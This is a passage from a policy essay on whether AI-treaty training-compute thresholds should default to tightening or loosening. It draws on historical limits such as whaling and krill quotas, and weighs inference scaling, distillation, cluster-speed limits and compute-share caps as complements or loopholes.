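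A smaller CCAMLR dispute shows how a veto can backfire on a member that asks for caution. Russia objected to the catch limit for Patagonian toothfish around South Georgia, arguing that vessels were catching too many young fish. Most members considered that claim refuted, but they could not adopt a limit without Russia's agreement. Fishing went ahead in 2022, 2023 and 2024 without a CCAMLR catch limit.

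### How closely the cases resemble AI training

These four cases show how a strict or lax default can go wrong, but not how often, because people remember limits that failed or caused a long dispute and forget the ones that officials quietly updated. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, for example, have tightened its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals several times.

| Limit | What changed | Can people undo a mistake? | Who has to comply |
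|---|---|---|---|
| Computer exports | Processor speed, up about 1.6-fold a year | Hardly, but an exported machine becomes obsolete | A small group of manufacturers |
| Cash reports | Prices, up about 4 per cent a year | Yes, by changing the number | Thousands of banks and other firms |
| Whaling | Numbers of some humpbacks, up about 7 per cent a year | Over decades, if enough whales survive | A few whaling countries |
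| Krill | Peninsula catch, up 118 per cent in one season | Unknown | Twelve vessels from five countries |
| AI training | Compute needed for a given capability, down threefold or more a year | Hardly, since developers can copy a model | Twelve developers with publicly known models above 10^25 FLOP |

Export controls on computers covered the technology whose pace of improvement was closest to AI's, but processors still improved only about half as fast as algorithms do by the most commonly cited estimate. A higher notification threshold replaced the 1996 limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers after four years, during which computers became about six times as fast. Training methods that improve threefold a year would gain that much in less than two years. Exporters found the six-month congressional review intolerable, but six months would be quick for a treaty amendment.

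Unlike the earlier limits, a compute threshold left unchanged also favours whoever wants to train more capable models. Inflation made the cash limit stricter, and the recovery of whales weakened the justification for the zero catch limit, so inaction favoured caution in both cases. The whaling moratorium has survived forty years of disagreement, which supports making strictness the default but does not suggest that a fixed FLOP number would have the same result.

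Whaling is almost a textbook case for waiting, because too strict a limit is easier to reverse than too loose a one. Whales not caught this year are still in the sea next year, so too strict a limit mostly postpones income, while hunting a species to extinction is permanent. Too loose an AI ban could also do permanent harm, but too strict a ban could do much more harm than postponing income.

The krill fishery's participants most resemble those of a compute treaty. A few well-funded operators do nearly all the fishing. Norway and China took 89 per cent of the catch in 2024/25, and both belong to a body in which either can block a change. But krill vessels compete for a single shared quota, which rewards whoever fishes fastest. A compute threshold applies to each training run separately, so one developer's run doesn't use up another's allowance. The rush that closed the fishery in August would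 have no direct equivalent under a treaty, although developers might hurry to finish large runs before a scheduled cut took effect.

How people respond to a limit they consider unreasonable depends a good deal on whether they can leave. American banks can't opt out of cash reporting, so they complain and comply. Japan left the whaling commission after decades of losing votes. An AI treaty on the MIRI model would make leaving far more dangerous than it was for Japan. That might keep the parties from leaving, but it would also make governments more careful about signing a treaty whose threshold could become stricter without their consent.

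A treaty can also lose legitimacy when its limits drift looser. In 2025 the coalition of conservation groups warned CCAMLR that its declining ambition could undermine its standing, according to that year's meeting report. Trathan and colleagues fear that an escalating conflict could bring back unregulated fishing. These remain risks, since no member has so far left over krill and the vessels stopped when the fishery closed.

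Compliance also depended on whether anyone could check. Before the moratorium, whaling was subject to quotas, but Soviet fleets misreported their catches, concealing roughly 180,000 whales over about three decades. The true figures came out only in the 1990s. The krill cap holds because a dozen large ships fish in known waters and report every few days. Training runs in big data centres could be similarly easy to check. Runs on a few dozen chips would be easier to hide, as the Soviet catches were, and a falling threshold eventually covers them.

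## Whether inference compute makes the direction matter less

A compute threshold counts only the operations used in training. Users can still get better answers from a finished model by using more computation each time they run it, which researchers call inference compute. If inference compute can substitute for training compute, governments may be arguing over whether to raise or lower a threshold that matters less every year.

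### How a finished model does better with more computation

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule of thumb that each token takes about two operations for every parameter in the model. One way to use more compute is to let the model write at length before it answers, working through the steps and correcting its mistakes.

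Another way to use inference compute is to make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 - (1 - *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts, and a 99 per cent chance in five hundred. Somebody still has to recognise the right answer, and extra attempts don't help if *p* is zero.

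Developers can also run teams of agents, copies of a model that run code, look things up and send each other messages. In September 2026 OpenAI used such a team to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached its proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on that problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens.

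OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the model. If it used a trillion parameters for each token, writing 130 billion tokens took about 2.6 x 10^23 operations. The agents also had to read messages and search results, which could have taken several times as many operations. Even if the total was ten times the amount used for writing, it would be less than 3 per cent of the operations in a 10^26 FLOP training run.

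### Reinforcement learning counts as training

Reinforcement learning is training, because the developer uses the model's answers to adjust its parameters. A threshold can therefore count it, as California's SB 53 does. People often group it with inference because the model generates huge numbers of answers in the process.

Training and inference compute are still closely linked. Ord (2025) argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning improves models mostly by teaching them to make good use of longer reasoning. According to the figures in Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, reinforcement learning alone added 6 percentage points to scores on a set of hard school mathematics problems, and reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28.

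Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the gains more evenly to reasoning training and longer thinking. It finds that early reasoning models improved on mathematics and science tests by as much as they would have with about ten times more pre-training, with about half of the improvement coming from each source. That split depends on a guess that two Claude models shared the same base model.

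Epoch AI also thinks the reasoning models it studied probably took less than 20 per cent more training compute than the models they came from. An increase that small would push few models over a threshold. Counting the compute used for reinforcement learning therefore closes an obvious loophole, but the threshold still doesn't capture most of the gain.

### How much inference replaces how much training

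In 2023, before reasoning models existed, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated how much inference compute it takes to replace training compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that a developer can cut training compute by about a factor of ten by increasing inference compute by somewhat more than a factor of ten.

A newer paper, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), combined public test scores with token counts and estimates of training compute, and produced a similar estimate. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300.

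Ruiloba Portilla estimates that using a tenth of the training compute requires 25 times as much inference (1.4 powers of ten), although those two token counts are only 14-fold apart. The comparison mixes models of different ages and relies on estimates of training compute, so neither figure is precise. Token counts also tend to overstate the increase in operations, since models with less training are usually smaller and use fewer operations per token.

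Inference compute can replace training compute only up to a point. Scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens in every release period Ruiloba Portilla examined, and models with more training compute scored higher at any inference budget. A cleaner comparison uses two OpenAI models released on the same day, one with about nine times the training compute of the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on a scientific programming test, but the smaller one gained more on an easier test.

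*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds the same pattern in a simplified mathematical model. In that model, extra inference beats extra training if the task is easy enough and the system can judge its own answers well, but the advantage of extra inference shrinks as tasks get harder.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run the most careful experiments. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly.

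| Test | Usual budget, upper end (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

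The software figures are low partly because the budgets were already large and the researchers less than doubled them. HealthBench is stronger evidence, because a budget 625 times as large made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result comes from only twelve problems and varied a lot between models.

Gains were larger in hacking, where an agent can test whether its attack worked. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model has an 80 per cent chance of completing. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14 for the best models. AISI had earlier found that it doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, so twenty times more inference was equivalent to about thirteen months of progress.

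### The case against relying on training thresholds

Heim and Koessler's 2024 case for thresholds depended on training compute being a usable guide to capability. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws built on that link could lose their effect as developers turned to reasoning models. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which might use 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10^27.

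If that were routine, bans at 10^25 and 10^26 would allow much the same capabilities to anyone who could pay for the inference. Either ban could also miss a dangerous system. Ord adds that someone could spend this heavily on a few important tasks and run the model cheaply the rest of the time.

Ansari examined the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code, and found that none of the thresholds ties a duty to inference. But a threshold can address inference indirectly. Ord notes that the code of practice for the EU's AI Act requires developers of covered models to consider inference when they assess risk. This requirement does not apply to models below the threshold.

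The usual exchange rates almost support Ord's example, because 10,000 times more inference would be worth about 700 times more training at 25 to 1. The main problem is that performance normally levels off long before inference increases that much. Ord acknowledges these plateaus, but he expects companies to keep finding ways to use more inference before the gains run out. He does not recommend abandoning thresholds, since the most capable systems will probably still use large amounts of compute for both training and inference.

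### One power of ten against three years of progress

Suppose that 100 times more inference compute improves performance as much as 10 times more training compute. With that much extra inference, a model trained at a limit of 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 10^25. That is a shift of one power of ten, compared with 1.4 from three years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year. Other ratios between inference and training make the shift larger.

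| Extra inference that replaces a factor of ten in training | Training equivalent of 100 times more inference | Years of threefold progress with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 10-fold | 2.1 |
| 25-fold (Ruiloba Portilla's estimate) | 27-fold | 3.0 |
| 14-fold (from the GPQA token counts) | 53-fold | 3.6 |
| 10-fold | 100-fold | 4.2 |

A hundredfold increase in inference raises capability about as much as two to four years of progress, which is too much for treaty drafters to ignore. But it does so whichever way the threshold drifts. After three years, a frozen threshold is 27 times as high as one that falls to a third of its value each year, and extra inference doesn't narrow the gap between the models allowed under each unless it helps the smaller model more.

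In the earlier decision example, the frozen threshold had a 55 per cent chance of permitting dangerous training after three years, and the falling one had a 17 per cent chance. If the parties had overlooked a tenfold gain from inference, those figures would rise to 81 and 42 per cent. The falling threshold would still cut the risk by almost 40 percentage points.

The harm from overlooking inference comes on the day of signing, when the chance that the threshold permits dangerous training would be 39 per cent instead of the intended 10. The parties could correct this by starting ten times lower, but they would be less sure of the right number, because how much training compute inference can replace depends on the task. As long as setting the threshold too high does more harm than setting it too low, that uncertainty is another reason to start low.

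The shift would also keep growing if people used more inference compute each year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If the inference compute used on a single hard problem grew that fast, the 25-to-1 rate would make it equivalent to about a threefold gain in training compute each year. If algorithmic progress added another threefold gain, a frozen threshold would loosen ninefold a year, and one that fell to a third of its level each year would still loosen threefold.

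This would eventually stop as scores level off, although Ruiloba Portilla finds that on most tests newer models can use more tokens before that happens. The faster estimates of algorithmic progress already include some of this gain, so adding the two would count that part twice. At MIRI's catch-up rate of sixtyfold a year, three years of progress would be worth a factor of more than 100,000, so a single hundredfold rise in inference would matter much less.

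Inference compute complicates any clause that revises the threshold in response to tests. AISI found that the time measure for hacking rose about 60 per cent faster over the past year when it tested models with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A treaty body that tested models with the smaller budget would underestimate both what they can do and how fast they are improving, and so would lower the threshold too slowly.

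### Inference still needs a capable model

OpenAI began the Navier–Stokes work after a new model, in training since 28 August, had done far better than its predecessors on internal tests. It described the model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and moved the agents to a further-trained version partway through. This suggests that the agents' work depended on recent training as well as the number of agents. OpenAI did not report giving Astra the same resources, so this isn't proof.

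AISI found that newer models gain more from extra inference compute than older ones do. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which more training increases the return to inference. A limit on training would then also limit how much inference can achieve, which makes it more important whether the threshold drifts tighter or looser.

Developers can adapt to a limit, though. Roberts and colleagues calculated that a developer with a fixed amount of training compute who plans to sample many answers should train a much smaller model on much more text than usual, so that each answer takes less compute. They confirmed this on models with fewer than a billion parameters. If it holds for large models, a training cap would permit somewhat more capability than today's models suggest, because most developers did not design those models for a cap.

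Inference also costs money every time a model is used. OpenAI told reporters that the Navier–Stokes effort cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and a second problem of that size would cost as much again. Ord calculates that if a model needs 100 times more inference for each task, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. That would slow a sudden effect on the whole economy, but it gives much less protection against somebody who needs only one answer, such as a missing step in making a biological weapon.

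The costs also fall over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the upper rate, a task that costs $50,000 now would cost $500 in two years. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that a higher cost may only reflect a larger task. If agents did a year of human work for a tenth of the wages, the recurring cost would hardly discourage anyone from using them.

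### When answers become training data

Developers can also use distillation, training a model to immediately give the answers that an earlier model reached only after long reasoning. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, improved this way. A neural network suggested promising moves, and a search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look further ahead. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen, and repeated the process.

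After 40 days, the network with search was rated 5,185, far above the best human players, who were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network reached 3,055, which is professional strength. Training had given the network much of the ability that once required search at inference time.

Nobody knows how well this would work with language models, whose outputs can rarely be judged as clearly as a win or loss in a game. In 2025 Ord had not seen developers succeed with it. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for it are now in place, because developers favour smaller models and inference is getting much cheaper, but public data can't show whether anyone is doing it.

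This possibility makes a permissive error worse, because lowering the threshold afterwards would not remove a dangerous model's answers from circulation.

The MIRI draft limits further training of older models to 10^23 FLOP. Both that number and the rule for counting compute matter. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on 130 billion tokens, the amount OpenAI's agents wrote, takes about 7.8 x 10^22 FLOP, so the draft would allow the run if inspectors approved it. If the limit fell each year to a third of the previous year's level, the run would be illegal after one year.

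The training run would be illegal from the start if inspectors also counted the 2.6 x 10^23 operations that might have gone into writing its training text. Ord reads the EU's rules as counting inference that a developer uses for training. A treaty would need an explicit rule for counting this compute, and another for text that comes from a different company.

### Limits on cluster speed

Rules about hardware can cover inference without defining it. The 2023 US executive order did this to some extent. Caputo notes that besides its threshold for models, it had one for data centres capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require a licence or monitoring for clusters faster than 10^18 operations a second, and *A Narrow Path* would start at 10^17.

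If the model behind OpenAI's agents had a trillion parameters, the agents used an average of about 8 x 10^17 operations a second just to generate their tokens. Chips rarely run at full speed, so the cluster's rated speed was probably above both Aguirre's threshold and the one in *A Narrow Path*, but it could easily have been below the American one. The sixteen H100 chips that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored would need about six months at full speed to generate the same number of tokens.

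Operators can avoid a speed limit more easily with inference than with training. Ord points out that inference doesn't have to happen in one large data centre. The agents' 2.7 million messages averaged fewer than nine a second, so an operator could probably spread such a team over many small sites. A speed limit would therefore have to cover all the chips one operator controls, and inspectors would have to find out who controls them.

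A training threshold would still catch runs that stay within a speed limit. A cluster running at Aguirre's limit of 10^18 operations per second could perform 3 x 10^25 operations in a year, thirty times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. As training methods and hardware improve, the same speed produces more capability, so a speed limit needs its own default for when the parties deadlock.

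Governments could also supervise inference through the companies that provide it, for example by making cloud providers identify their customers. Ansari rated twenty such mechanisms and found that companies already use the underlying technology for fifteen of them. None was adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself. That is a serious gap for a treaty between rival powers, and a limit on large training sites remains easier to check.

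### Limits on the share of compute spent on research

Two proposals from the AI Futures Project would limit how much of a company's compute goes towards making AI more capable. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies might have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety work that they publish, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. Alternatively, companies could automate AI research using only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

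Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of compute that each company uses for capabilities research, which includes training, experiments, data generation and the inference that supports them. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would check the disclosures. In their example, capabilities research takes 64 per cent of a company's compute. They roughly estimate that capping it at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

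This would cover the small experiments that a training threshold misses. Final training runs use less than half of research compute, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which looked at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch had earlier made a similar estimate for OpenAI. But auditors would have to decide which projects improve capabilities. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat.

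A cap set as a share of compute also rises in absolute terms as computing capacity grows. Epoch AI reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If a company's capacity kept growing at that rate, 15 per cent of it would, after about eighteen months, equal 64 per cent of what the company had at the start. Research would still be slower than without the cap, but research compute would keep growing unless the parties agreed to lower the percentage. A training threshold instead sets an absolute limit on each run, and it also applies to a military laboratory with no customers to serve.

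Larsen and Dean don't expect a year's delay to be enough, and would use it to put a lasting agreement in place, perhaps MIRI's. Both proposals also let customers buy as much inference as they like, and moving compute out of research would leave more for customers to buy. The training threshold would then still have to limit how capable a model those customers can run.
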